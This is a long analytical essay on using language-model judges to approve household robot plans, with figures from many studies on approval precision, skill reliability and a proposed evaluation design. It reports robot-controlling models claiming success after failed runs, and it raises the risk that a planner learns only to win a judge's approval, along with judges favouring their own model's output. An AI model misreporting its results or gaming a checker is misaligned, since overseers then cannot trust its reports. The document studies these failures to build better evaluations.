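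Real tasks vary this much in difficulty, at least in mathematics. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, succeeds on average in 27% of its attempts at problems from one dataset. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) similarly divides tasks into easy and hard ones to model what happens when an imperfect checker reviews repeated attempts.

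The strict judge in the last row approves only 70% of good plans and 2% of bad ones. After five attempts, the robot has a good plan for nearly as many tasks as with the original judge, and a bad plan for a quarter as many. Rejecting some good plans does little harm if the planner can easily write another.

### When the planner learns from rejections

Attempts are not independent if the judge explains its rejections. The explanation may help the planner fix the plan, or only help it write something the judge will accept.

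Suppose the planner revises the 66 plans that the judge rejected in the first example, and the judge reviews each once more. If the feedback makes 70% of the revised plans good, the judge approves 78 of the 100 plans in total, with a precision of 88%. If the revised plans are no better than before but the judge now approves half of the bad ones, it approves 75 in total, with a precision of 60%. The approval rates are almost the same, so a rising approval rate doesn't show that the plans are getting better.

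There is some evidence for each effect. In PerceptTwin, feedback greatly raised GPT-5's success rate, and Gauthier and colleagues found no false approvals among the judge's final answers for the main tasks. This suggests the feedback mostly repaired the plans. However, the judge approved fewer than 40 plans, so a true rate of nearly one false approval in ten would also fit the results.

In the kitchen experiments by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 received feedback only on blocked steps. It fixed nearly all of them, but its latent failures nearly doubled. The feedback didn't come from a judge, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to hide its errors. But a judge that noticed only blocked steps would have approved many more plans after the feedback than before, including many with spoiled food.

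Neither study compares the precision of first-round approvals with the precision of approvals after feedback. That comparison would show fairly directly whether a planner was learning only to get the judge's approval.

### Faulty steps and faulty plans

Hariharan and colleagues scored their judges on individual actions, and the best judge found up to 90% of the errors. The share of faulty plans in which it finds every error may be lower. If a plan has three errors and the judge has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). In the remaining cases, the plan will still be faulty after the planner fixes everything the judge flagged.

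A judge that only has to reject the plan has an easier task, because it needs to find just one fault. Under the same assumptions, it would miss all three in only one plan out of 1,000. But after the planner fixes the faults that the judge found, the revised plan contains only those that it missed. The judge may find a fault on a second reading if it missed it by chance, but will probably miss it every time if it lacks the information that the robot has one arm.

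Faults also tend to cluster, which makes the step-level score harder to interpret. Suppose ten plans have nine faults each and another ten have one fault each. A judge that finds every fault in the first ten plans and none in the others catches 90 of the 100 faults but approves half of the faulty plans.

Mistaken flags also add up over the steps of a plan, so a judge that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps would reject about a third of good 20-step plans (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

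Agents that do office work on computers show a similar gap between completing parts of a task and completing all of it. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 842 tasks, each with a list of criteria for the finished work. With written guidance on how to do the work, Claude Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the criteria in an average task, but all of them in only 40.9% of tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 70.0% and 12.6%.

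### What robot agents believed they had achieved

A planner's report that it has finished is also a kind of approval, although it comes after the robot has acted and from the model that chose the actions. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, put four language models in charge of a simulated robot in a home with a kitchen and a living room. The models called tools to look around, move, grab and place objects, and each tool returned text. At the end, the model stated whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared its statement with the objects' positions in the simulator's record.

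In one task, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube in a cupboard. In the other, it had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant putting one of them down somewhere else first.

| Model | Cupboard task: runs | Actual success | Swapping task: runs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
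| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run, including about 75 swaps that had failed. The precision of its reports on swapping was 75.5%, equal to its success rate, so the reports gave no information about which runs had worked. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success after some failures. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so its 34 runs can't show whether it would have noticed a failure.

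Models also sometimes failed because they wrongly judged a task complete before starting it, and still did not attempt it after ten requests. The system's memory of past tasks also stored each model's own assessment of its success. Shaji and colleagues suspect that incorrect entries explain why Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at swapping as its memory grew.

These are 2025 models, and the researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen in compressed versions that may perform worse. Every run also started from the same arrangement, so the hundreds of runs cover only two situations. Still, the results are a good reason to add a separate check, such as a judge that reads the positions of the mug and cube from the simulator instead of relying on the agent's account.

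### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A separate judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. If the planner has a one-armed robot pick up the milk before opening the fridge, a judge built on the same model may well miss the error. Self-preference is a different problem, in which a judge favours its own model's output over equally good output from other models. Such a judge may approve a faulty plan from its own model but would reject the same fault in another model's plan.

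Different language models often miss the same errors. In the mathematics data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of eight language-model judges. Models also tend to struggle with the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their solve rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

This limits how much a panel of judges can help. Suppose three judges vote, and each approves 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, the majority approves 97.2% of good plans and 2.8% of bad ones, which raises precision from 79% to 94%.

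Now suppose that an eighth of the bad plans are deceptive. Each judge approves a deceptive plan 80% of the time and never approves any other bad plan, so each still approves 10% of bad plans overall. The majority approves a deceptive plan 89.6% of the time, which is 11.2% of bad plans overall. Precision falls slightly, from 79.4% with one judge to 78.8% with the majority.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for this. If *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ are the shares of good and bad candidates that a majority of *k* judges approves, voting lowers the best achievable precision when

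*F*ₖ ÷ *F*₁ > *T*ₖ ÷ *T*₁

Voting by a panel of judges hurts when it increases false approvals by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened with real judges on a set of maths problems but not on a set of science questions, so we need to test whether a panel helps for each kind of task.

There is much less evidence about household plans. In PerceptTwin, the judge and all three planners came from the GPT-5 family. There was no judge from another family for comparison, so the results can't show how much shared blind spots or self-preference affected the judge's verdicts.

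One way to check a judge for self-preference is to have another model judge the same runs. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven agents that carried out requests on a simulated phone. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the agents, including itself. When Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the same runs, the two judges agreed in 96.4% of cases on whether the task had succeeded. This makes a large overall bias unlikely, though a small one could still affect a close comparison between the two models. High agreement could also mean that both judges miss the same errors, so their verdicts still need to be compared with human ones.

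### How often judges agree with people

Ning and colleagues had people label 100 of the runs. The judge agreed with them on 95.7% of individual criteria and 97.0% of whole-task verdicts. Tasks averaged about five criteria, so if the judge's errors had been independent, it would have matched the human labels on every criterion in only about 80% of tasks. Whole-task agreement was higher than that partly because a task with several failures still fails if the judge misses one of them.

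These figures also imply that the judge's approvals have high precision. The agents completed about 35% of tasks on average. If the judge approved about 35 of the 100 runs and all three disagreements were false approvals, about 91% of its approvals would still be correct.

Other judges have done less well. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to judge agents on live websites. They agreed with it on 41 of 50 checks of intermediate goals (82%) and 43 of 50 final verdicts (86%). They don't say how many of the seven wrong final verdicts were false approvals. If the judge approved 20 of the 50 runs, for example, its precision could be anywhere from 65% to 100%, depending on that number.

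Researchers rarely measure the precision of judges' approvals of robot plans. Neither Grigorev and colleagues nor Hariharan and colleagues scored verdicts on whole plans, and Ramani and colleagues did so only for formal planning problems. The phone and web judges also had an easier job in one respect, because they saw what the agent had done, whereas a judge that approves a robot's plan beforehand can only predict what will happen.

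Even so, the case for using a judge is strong. Goal tests written in advance can't cover open-vocabulary tasks, and few residents would want to review a 20-step plan before each chore. A language model can compare any request with any description of the result. The judge in the first example is imperfect, but it still raises the share of good plans among those the robot runs from 30% to 79%.

The alternatives also make mistakes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) says that a simulator's check guarantees nothing until someone has measured its error against real outcomes. The paper recommends matching a system's reliance on a language model to the model's demonstrated reliability. Its example is KnowNo, a robot planner that scores several possible next actions. KnowNo's developers use instructions with known correct actions to set a score threshold for the user's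 chosen success rate. If exactly one action scores above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

Developers could calibrate a judge in much the same way, by collecting plans with known outcomes and setting an approval threshold strict enough to keep false approvals below a chosen rate. This would work only if those plans resembled the ones the robot would later carry out. For example, a threshold set on tidying tasks may be far too lenient for cooking.

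### Whether agreement extends to preferences

Judges can apply preferences well when someone has written them down. In *iPrefBench*, the two model judges had the user's true profile and any relevant wishes that the agent hadn't been told. They agreed on 95.9% of the criteria about the user's own choices, such as which restaurant to book, and on 95.7% of those about completing the required actions. AdaPlanBench's judge also had the full list of constraints, and it matched human labels in about 90% of turns.

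The agents in *iPrefBench* show how much harder the task is without that information, even with a history of 3,051 past events and the chance to ask the simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged so reliably, completed 83.1% of the required actions but made only 64.8% of the user-dependent choices correctly. It got 41.5% right among choices that the history couldn't settle, such as the number of people at a dinner. A judge that doesn't know how Ben feels about milk in the fridge door is in a similar position.

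High agreement about goals is therefore weak evidence that the plans a judge approves respect preferences it hasn't been given. If the judge in the first example checks only goals, and a quarter of the plans it correctly approves would upset someone in the home, its precision is 79% for goals but 60% for joint success.

Asking the user can help a lot. When Ning and colleagues added a stage for questions before the agent acted, Claude Sonnet 5 chose correctly in 82.0% of the cases that the history couldn't settle, and its success rate on whole tasks rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. It also asked about 1.4 times per task instead of 0.24, and more than half of what it asked for was unnecessary or repeated. A judge could likewise withhold approval from plan D until the robot has asked Ben about the fridge door. The judge would first have to recognise that the residents might disagree about where the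 milk goes, and the agents in *iPrefBench* often missed such open questions.

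## From an approved plan to a finished task in a real home

A judge that approves plan D has compared a request with a simulated result. The resident wants to know whether the milk will actually be in the fridge door ten minutes later. That follows from the approval only if four premises hold:

1. The scene model matches the home.
2. Skills that work in the model also work on the robot.
3. The judge is right that the result meets the request.
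4. The judge's view of what is acceptable matches the residents' view.

The chance that all four hold is a product, in which each factor assumes that the ones before it hold:

P(all four) = P(scene) × P(skills) × P(goal) × P(preferences)

Multiplying 95% for the scene, 81% for the skills, 95% for the goal and 90% for the preferences gives about 66%. The true success rate would probably be a bit higher, because a false premise can be harmless. For example, a map that leaves out the toaster doesn't affect a plan for the milk.

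False approvals and unstated preferences lower the last two factors. The first two depend on the room and the robot, so even a perfect judge can't raise them.

### Objects that the scene model gets wrong

A robot that scans a kitchen with the fridge closed can't see the medicine inside. *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real* (Pan, Shome and Kavraki, 2024) describes a similar case, in which the robot knows that an object is in a drawer but can't know its position until the drawer is open. Its other examples are two identical paper bags holding different groceries, and a simulation that wrongly predicts where an object will go when the robot pushes it.

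Their system leaves gaps in the plan for actions like these. During execution, a separate routine fills each gap using what the robot can now see. If the routine fails, the system treats the failure as a new constraint and looks for another plan. In 40 trials on a real robot, it succeeded more often and with fewer actions than an earlier method. This is a sensible way to handle missing information, but a judge who reviews the plan beforehand can't see the result of a step the robot hasn't worked out yet.

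A robot can also misidentify an object it sees. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARK, in which a language model writes a plan using object names and the robot looks up each object's position when it reaches the relevant step. In trials, the vision model sometimes mistook a spoon's handle for a knife, and the robot put the spoon in the wrong place. SPARK's check after a grasp measures only the gap between the gripper's fingers, so it doesn't catch this kind of error and would pass a robot that had picked up juice instead of milk.

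Even small errors in position can make a robot fail. Grant and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding faults to the vision of a robot that otherwise succeeded in 76.7% of trials. When they shifted the camera's assumed position by 2 cm and its angle by one degree, success fell to 47.0%. Random depth errors of about 5% of the distance lowered it to 29.0%. A judge that works from text would probably not detect such errors, since the milk is still "on the counter" if the map places it 2 cm too far to the left.

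### People who move things

The scene can also change after the judge has approved the plan. Grant and colleagues tested this in simulation by sliding the target object while the robot was working. A fixed plan with no recovery succeeded in 117 of 150 trials when the object stayed still, but in only 3 when it moved 10 cm.

The robot then compared new camera images with its stored positions and, after a failed attempt, located the object again and retried. These steps raised success from 3 to 90 of 150 without any change to the plan. They didn't help much when the robot had confused the target with a similar object. Two of the ten tasks stayed at 0 to 2 successes out of 15 with every method.

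In tests of the approach on a physical arm, the operator moved objects or their destinations by up to about 70 cm after the planner had written its plan. The robot succeeded in 38 of 40 trials, as judged by the operator, and needed only the original plan in 36. Both failures involved a shiny metal spoon whose height the depth camera overestimated by 7 to 9 cm.

An approved plan can still work after a carton is moved if the robot looks again before each step. People's movements are harder to handle because the approval itself may depend on where people are. PerceptTwin's judge, for example, flagged the use of a knife near a person. It might have approved the same plan if nobody had been in the room during the scan. If a child then walked in, the robot would need a new safety check, even though the plan and the objects were unchanged.

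Simulators can hide slow responses by pausing while the model runs. The AI company Anthropic pauses the simulator between model calls when it tests how well language models control robots directly, because many tests would otherwise fail from slow reactions. It presents the results as a best-case estimate. Delay matters less when the planner finishes before the robot moves, but it matters a lot when the robot has to replan with someone standing in its way.

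### State changes that exist only as text

PerceptTwin records slicing only as text and doesn't model the blade, the pressure or the pepper rolling away. The judge may be right that a sliced pepper satisfies the request, but its approval is not evidence that the robot can slice one.

*Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar text-based simulation to check each step before running it. Checking preconditions this way catches many planning errors, but a physical task may also depend on which part of an object the robot holds. When a Franka arm had to plug in a charger and put a probe in its rack, versions of the system that didn't describe the expected result of each step succeeded only half the time, because they often failed to specify the right part to grasp.

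The gap is even clearer in surface wiping, which Grant and colleagues tested in a simulator that models contact forces. A planner with only basic movement skills produced a sensible back-and-forth path over the dirt, but the robot failed in all 20 trials because it couldn't control its force or cover the whole area. With a purpose-built scrubbing skill, it succeeded in 57 of 100 trials. Both versions could have scored 100% in a simulator where "wipe table" just sets the table to clean.

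They found a similar gap when a robot had to fit a nut over a square peg. It grasped the nut in 55 of 100 trials and carried it above the peg in 53, but fitted it over the peg in only 2. In a text record, going from "nut above peg" to "nut on peg" would take just one line.

### How skill reliability adds up

Even with a perfect scene model, each physical skill works only some of the time. If each skill succeeds independently with probability *r*, a correct plan of *n* steps finishes with probability *r*ⁿ, the same formula as for executable steps.

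Plan D has seven steps. If each skill succeeds 97% of the time, the plan finishes about 81% of the time (0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81). PerceptTwin's hardest task takes at least 17 steps, and a correct 17-step plan would finish only about 60% of the time at the same reliability.

A robot can do better if it notices a failure and tries again. Suppose it notices a share *d* of its failures and gets one more attempt at each. The chance that a step succeeds is then

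*r* + (1 − *r*) × *d* × *r*

The table shows how often a correct seven-step plan would finish.

| Reliability of each skill | No retries | One retry, half of failures noticed | One retry, all failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 67% | 93% |
| 97% | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 93% | 97% | 99.9% |

Skills that are 90% reliable, with one retry after every failure, succeed as often as skills that are 99% reliable without retries. Improving a robot's ability to notice failures may therefore be easier than making every skill nearly perfect.

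This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If the arm is too weak to open the fridge door, it will fail every time. A failure can also make another attempt impossible, for example if the robot drops an egg.

Garrabé and colleagues tested retries in a simulated home, where a one-armed robot moved objects. Each grasp had a 10% chance of failing. Each task needed one successful grasp, so a perfect planner with one attempt would be expected to succeed in about 90% of tasks. Using Llama 3.1, a small 2024 model, their system succeeded in 87.3% of runs without feedback and 96.0% when it received error feedback and could try again. Because 96.0% is above the 90% expected from a perfect planner with one attempt, retried grasps very likely account for some of the gain.

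In a real home, the robot also has to detect its own failures, because nothing signals them unless a resident is watching. Grant and colleagues compared a robot that relied on its own checks with one that received feedback from the simulator on whether each attempt had succeeded. Average success rates across all tasks were close, at 74.4% and 77.8% respectively. But in one version of a task with a wine rack, the robot succeeded in 35 of 50 trials with the simulator's feedback and only 2 without it.

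Replanning can help when the original plan no longer works, but it isn't always the best response. When objects moved 10 cm, a robot that requested a new plan after every failure succeeded in 72 of 150 trials. One that first located the objects again and retried succeeded in 91, although the difference is uncertain because results varied a lot between tasks. A new plan also needs its own check, because the judge approved only plan D, not whatever the planner writes after the door sticks.

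### SayCan's two success rates

When Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan in 2022, they measured plan success and execution success separately, and later studies have reused the distinction. A plan succeeds if the chosen skills are right for the instruction, whether or not the robot manages to perform them. Execution succeeds if the robot completes the task.

A wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper was given 101 instructions. Three people judged whether each plan could carry out the instruction, and three people watched the robot and judged whether it had done so. In both cases, two of the three had to agree. The robot worked in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in the real office kitchen that the mock one copied.

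| Type of instruction (number) | Mock kitchen: plan / execution | Real kitchen: plan / execution |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | 100% / 100% | 93% / 87% |
| Vague about the object, "bring me a fruit" (15) | 67% / 47% | 60% / 40% |
| Vague about the action, "restock the chips" (15) | 100% / 93% | 93% / 73% |
| Fully spelled out, "move the chips" (15) | 93% / 87% | 93% / 47% |
| Dependent on the current state (11) | 64% / 55% | 64% / 55% |
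| Crowdsourced wording (15) | 87% / 87% | 73% / 60% |
| Many steps (15) | 73% / 47% | 73% / 47% |
| All (101) | 84% / 74% | 81% / 60% |

Plan success was 3 percentage points lower in the real kitchen than in the mock one, while execution success was 14 points lower. An evaluator who looked only at the plans would have found the two kitchens almost equally easy. If every successful run followed a valid plan, the robot completed about 88% of its valid plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one.

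The results for each type of instruction are less certain. The spelled-out instructions mirrored those that were vague about the action, so the robot had to do much the same things for both. In the real kitchen, it planned 14 of 15 correctly in each group but completed 7 in one and 11 in the other, a difference that is probably partly due to luck.

The gap between planning and execution was widest for drawer tasks. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 tasks correctly but completed only 33%, because the physical skills failed when the robot used them one after another. A seven-step plan would succeed at a similar rate if each skill were about 85% reliable.

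About 65% of the planning errors came from the language model, which often stopped too early on long tasks, for example after bringing one of two objects. The other 35% came from SayCan's estimates of which skills could succeed. These estimates were usually the cause when a plan depended on the current state, so some apparent planning failures began with an error about the scene. SayCan also had no reliable way of detecting that a skill had failed.

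### The same instructions with a smaller model

*InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024) used SayCan's 101 instructions to test a planner small enough to run on the robot's own computer. The planner, a version of Mistral 7B, has about 7 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion for SayCan's model. Before a plan runs, a separate program checks whether the robot can reach the object without a collision.

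Ly and colleagues report 83% plan success and 82% execution success, while SayCan got 84% and 74% in the mock kitchen. They interpret their one-point gap as a sign that the reachability check removes plans that would otherwise fail, and the figures suggest this too. But they don't say that a physical robot carried out these instructions. If the execution rate comes from simulation, it doesn't include failures such as slipping grasps or stuck drawers, and comparing it with SayCan's 74% would be biased against SayCan.

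The comparison of plans also has a problem, because Ly and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on five kinds of task that cover the actions these instructions need. Without fine-tuning, Mistral planned correctly only 59% of the time and sometimes told the robot to go to a store.

The physical trials used a Toyota Human Support Robot and a four-legged ANYmal robot with an arm. Each robot planned correctly in all 10 trials when the object was visible and within reach, and in all 10 when it first had to report that it couldn't find the object and ask the user for guidance. When it had to ask for help twice, each planned correctly in 9 of 10 trials. These results show that a small planner can use a person's help well, but they don't measure how often anyone received the object.

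### Physical trials in 2025 and 2026

Grant and colleagues ran 220 physical trials of SPARK, with 20 for each combination of task and robot. The robots succeeded in 165, or 75%. The table lists the reported causes of failure.

| Robot | Task | Successes out of 20 | Reported causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e arm | Put utensils in a bowl | 18 | Spoon beside the bowl, or hidden behind it |
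| UR10e arm | Put utensils in a tray | 20 | None |
| UR10e arm | Put a soft toy in a bowl | 20 | None |
| UR10e arm | Stack blocks | 19 | Gripper hit something and the arm stopped |
| Franka arm | Put utensils in a tray | 16 | Mainly spoon handles mistaken for knives |
| Franka arm | Wash a plate | 20 | None |
| Franka arm | Pour from a mug | 13 | Handle located wrongly, or planner chose the wrong tilting skill |
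| Franka arm | Sweep into a dustpan | 11 | Bad grip on the brush, or unsteady sweeping angle |
| Franka arm | Fold a T-shirt | 10 | Hem not found on dark fabric |
| Two Franka arms | Fold a T-shirt | 6 | Hem out of reach, or planner gave the arms incompatible jobs |
| Two Franka arms | Sort silverware | 12 | Objects located wrongly, arms clashed or targets out of reach |

The UR10e arm succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials on each task, which is impressive for a system that wasn't trained on those tasks. However, a robot with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in 20 out of 20 trials about 12% of the time. The other robots had harder tasks and a different planner, so we can't tell from the table which robot or planner is better.

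Most of the listed causes of failure concern vision, grasping or reach. The planner was at fault in some of the mug and two-arm trials, but the study doesn't give a full count for each cause. Failures also add up within a plan. In the two-arm shirt task, the robots folded the sleeves in 15 of 20 trials but completed all three folds in only 6.

*Butter-Bench* (2025) tests the planner's decisions more than the robot's grip. The startup Andon Labs gave language models control of a small wheeled robot, which DIGITIMES identifies as a TurtleBot 4 Standard. The models had to help someone who asked for the butter. The tests took place in the company's office, according to lukaspetersson in *Our LLM-controlled office robot can't pass butter*.

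Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average completion rate at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%. On the task of noticing an absence, every model scored 0% and people scored 100%. The models' rates on individual tasks are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that each model had about five trials per task, so differences between models may be partly luck.

The human score lets us separate the planner's failures from the robot's. According to *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the people sat at a computer and steered the robot the same way a model would. Judging by their score, the robot was capable of nearly all the tasks, so most of the models' failures must have come from their own decisions. But the models tested were from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

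Offices and laboratories are easier than homes in some ways. SPARK's single arms had fixed cameras above and beside the work area, and Grant and colleagues tuned the controls separately for each robot. SayCan's robot knew the five locations it might have to visit. Huh and colleagues' humanoid worked in a kitchen that was new to the system, which is closer to what a household robot would face. But a test in one kitchen can't show how much success varies from home to home.

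### Whether the planner or the skills cause the failures

As planners improve, failures of the physical skills matter more. *LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026) studied this with GPT-6 Astra as the planner for a simulated arm. The tasks required memory, such as putting a cube on a target a given number of times. A learned network, the executor, turned the planner's instructions into movement.

The system completed 81.9% of 800 trials. When the executor instead received correct instructions directly from the simulator, it completed 82.2%, so a better planner could have added very little. On a peg-insertion task, the executor succeeded in only 9 of 50 trials even with correct instructions.

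The system completed 93.5% of the trials when a conventional motion planner replaced the learned executor. The two versions received different notes about the tasks, so the change of executor may not explain the whole improvement. Of the 52 failures, 35 happened because the motion planner couldn't find a path.

Jiang and colleagues also compared two kinds of memory for the planner. With the learned executor, each version succeeded in 104 of 128 trials. Their outcomes differed in 14 trials, and in 12 of these the difference came from executor errors, such as closing the gripper on nothing or pressing a button too late. In two trials, the robot failed at first but succeeded when the researchers replayed exactly the same commands. A judge's approval of those commands would have been correct only for the second run.

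## A study that would show whether approved plans succeed

To find out how often approved plans succeed in real homes, researchers would have to record five things about each plan: whether every step can run, whether the plan achieves the goal, whether the people it affects accept it, what verdict the judge gave beforehand, and what happened when a physical robot tried it. The benchmarks and case studies described so far each cover only some of these.

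| Study | Executability | Goal achievement | Real people's preferences | Judge's verdict before execution | Physical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome plans (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by reading the plan | No | No | No |
| SIMMER (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | Listed hazards only | No | No | No |
| DESPITE (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Housekeep (Han and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | Annotators, not residents | No | No |
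| AdaPlanBench (Liu and colleagues) | No | Rated by models | No | Yes | No |
| ICLHF (Li and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | Raters applied a given preference | No | Demonstration only |
| PerceptTwin (Gauthier and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in simulation | No | Yes | No |
| Garrabé and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | One step at a time | Yes |
| Verify2Act (Eze and Crick) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, by a trained critic | Yes |
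| SayCan (Ahn and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SPARK (Grant and colleagues) | Yes, during the run | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Butter-Bench (Andon Labs) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies pairs a language model's verdict on a whole plan with either a physical run of that plan or the preferences of people who live with the result.

Three other papers from 2026 fill some of the gaps. *GAVEL* checks a language model's plan for preconditions, goal completion and safety before execution, but its evaluation uses BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated household benchmark. *Pack It My Way* had a robot pack according to the preferences of 12 participants. It compared relaying those preferences through a human expert with relaying them through a voice agent, so it doesn't show whether a judge can tell good plans from bad ones. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective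 Robot Navigation* collected people's preferences about a robot's speed, route and distance from them, but the robot didn't act on those preferences during the user study.

### The closest existing experiment

Eze and Crick's experiment comes closest to such a study because the robot also ran plans that the critic hadn't approved. The experiment compared four ways of choosing a plan for the same robot arm, with 60 runs each. The robot succeeded in 50 runs with the full system and in 32 when it ran the planner's first proposal.

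Better plans can explain only about 7 of the 30 percentage points gained with the critic, because the planner's first proposal was already correct in 93% of runs. Most of the gain came from fewer physical failures, although every method used the same skills. The critic may have selected plans that were easier to carry out, or the difference may have been due to chance. If the operator who judged success knew which method was running, that could also have contributed to the gain.

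One of the other methods used a weaker network to predict the result of each plan. Its critic failed to approve 38% of the plans before the attempts ran out, and the robot ran them anyway. Eze and Crick report that these plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for approved plans. With only about 20 unapproved plans, the difference is probably due to chance, but the results give no sign that approved plans were more likely to succeed. This comparison would have been impossible if the study had included only approved plans.

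This method's plans were correct in 95% of runs, so even a perfect critic would have had few incorrect plans to catch. A better test would use requests that the planner often gets wrong.

### Design of the missing study

A study that covers all five columns could work like this:

1. Residents of several dozen homes write down, in their own words, whatever they would ask a robot to do over two weeks. The researchers draw a random sample of these requests.
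2. Before anyone sees a plan, the person who made the request lists what would count as done. Everyone the task affects lists what they would object to.
3. The robot scans the room, the planner writes a plan and the judge gives a verdict. The researchers save the scan, the plan, the verdict and the reason, and nobody changes them afterwards.
4. Safety reviewers who don't know the verdict mark any plan that is too dangerous to run.
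5. The robot runs the approved plans and a random sample of the rejected ones, leaving out those that the reviewers marked. The order is random, and the operator doesn't know the verdicts.
6. Raters who don't know the verdict score each result against the list of goal conditions.
7. The residents say whether they accept what the robot did and what it changed.
8. The researchers record the cause of each failure.

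A random sample keeps vague requests such as "prep the vegetables", which benchmark designers tend to remove. The study shouldn't give the planner or the judge the residents' lists unless a robot in ordinary use would have them.

If the planner revises a plan after a rejection, the researchers should save every version with its verdict so they can compare the precision of first-round approvals with that of later ones. During a run, the robot may look again for a carton that someone has moved. But if it writes a new plan, the approved plan has failed, and the researchers should score the new one separately.

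The team could first test the judge with little effort by putting errors into good plans. *GuideFetch* (2026), a system for assistive robot dogs, has a checker that rejected all 32 plans containing a deliberate error and accepted both valid ones. It also accepted all 180 plans that a language model wrote, yet in simulation the robot completed only 72 of 90 missions when it did the tasks in sequence. This kind of test can identify a useless checker but can't predict how often accepted plans will succeed.

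### Why the robot must also run rejected plans

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) gives a full count of a verifier's verdicts and the outcomes for software agents on retail tasks. The verifier could reject an episode after the agent had finished, and the researchers knew which episodes were correct.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Not rejected | 76 | 54 |
| Rejected | 16 | 83 |

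Of the 130 episodes that the verifier approved, 58% were correct, compared with 40% of all episodes. Scoring only those 130 would give 58% whether the verifier had rejected 16 correct episodes (17% of all correct episodes) or 60 (44%). On airline tasks, the same kind of verifier rejected 7 of 17 correct episodes, so the rate of wrongful rejection can vary a lot between tasks.

Researchers can estimate this rate by having the robot run a random sample of the rejected plans. Suppose the judge approves 300 plans and rejects 200, and safety reviewers rule out 40 of the rejected ones. The robot runs a random 60 of the remaining 160, and 15 are good. That 25% suggests about 40 good plans among the 160. If physical runs also show that about 240 of the approved plans are good, the judge approved roughly 240 of 280 good plans, or 86%.

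The rejected plans should come from as many different requests as possible, because a judge's mistakes can cluster on a few requests. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of other agents. Between 88% and 96% of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every answer to their task. PerceptTwin's judge made two mistaken rejections, and both concerned the same tower of blocks. If 60 rejected plans came from only five requests, the result would depend heavily on whether the judge had misread one of the five.

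### Plans that are too dangerous to run

If the safety reviewers rule out a plan that the judge approved, it counts as a false approval, even though the robot never runs it. Suppose the judge approves 100 plans, the reviewers rule out 4, and 80 of the other 96 succeed and suit the residents. Approval precision is then 80%. Leaving out the four dangerous plans would raise it to 83% (80 of 96) by ignoring the judge's worst mistakes.

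If the reviewers agree with the judge that a plan is dangerous, the judge was right to reject it. If the reviewers disagree with one another, the researchers can calculate the results twice, counting the disputed plans first as bad and then as good. If the two results are close, the disagreement doesn't matter much.

Researchers can test some dangerous plans by giving the robot harmless props. Gauthier and colleagues used a plastic toy and changed its label in the robot's map to "bomb". A household study could similarly use a blunt knife and a mannequin. These runs would show whether the plan achieves its goal and how close the knife comes to the mannequin. They wouldn't show how a real person would move, so the researchers should report these runs separately.

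### Scoring goals and preferences

Raters other than the robot's operator should judge each run by watching a video and inspecting the room. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) warns that human operators introduce bias when they record successes and failures. An operator who has spent a morning setting up a robot may record a success even if a carton lands slightly outside the fridge door shelf. The raters should also check for failures that a resident might not notice, such as a stove left on.

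Physical failures can also distort the residents' answers. If the robot drops the milk, Ben's answer will mostly reflect his annoyance about the floor, not whether he minds milk in the fridge door. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) avoided this problem in a study with 10 adults with severe motor impairments. A person controlled the robot's arm remotely so that it handled objects consistently while participants considered its speed, distance and notifications. In the household study, an operator could steer the robot through the same plan after a physical failure and then ask the residents whether they accept it. This would also provide preference scores for plans that the robot couldn't finish on its own.

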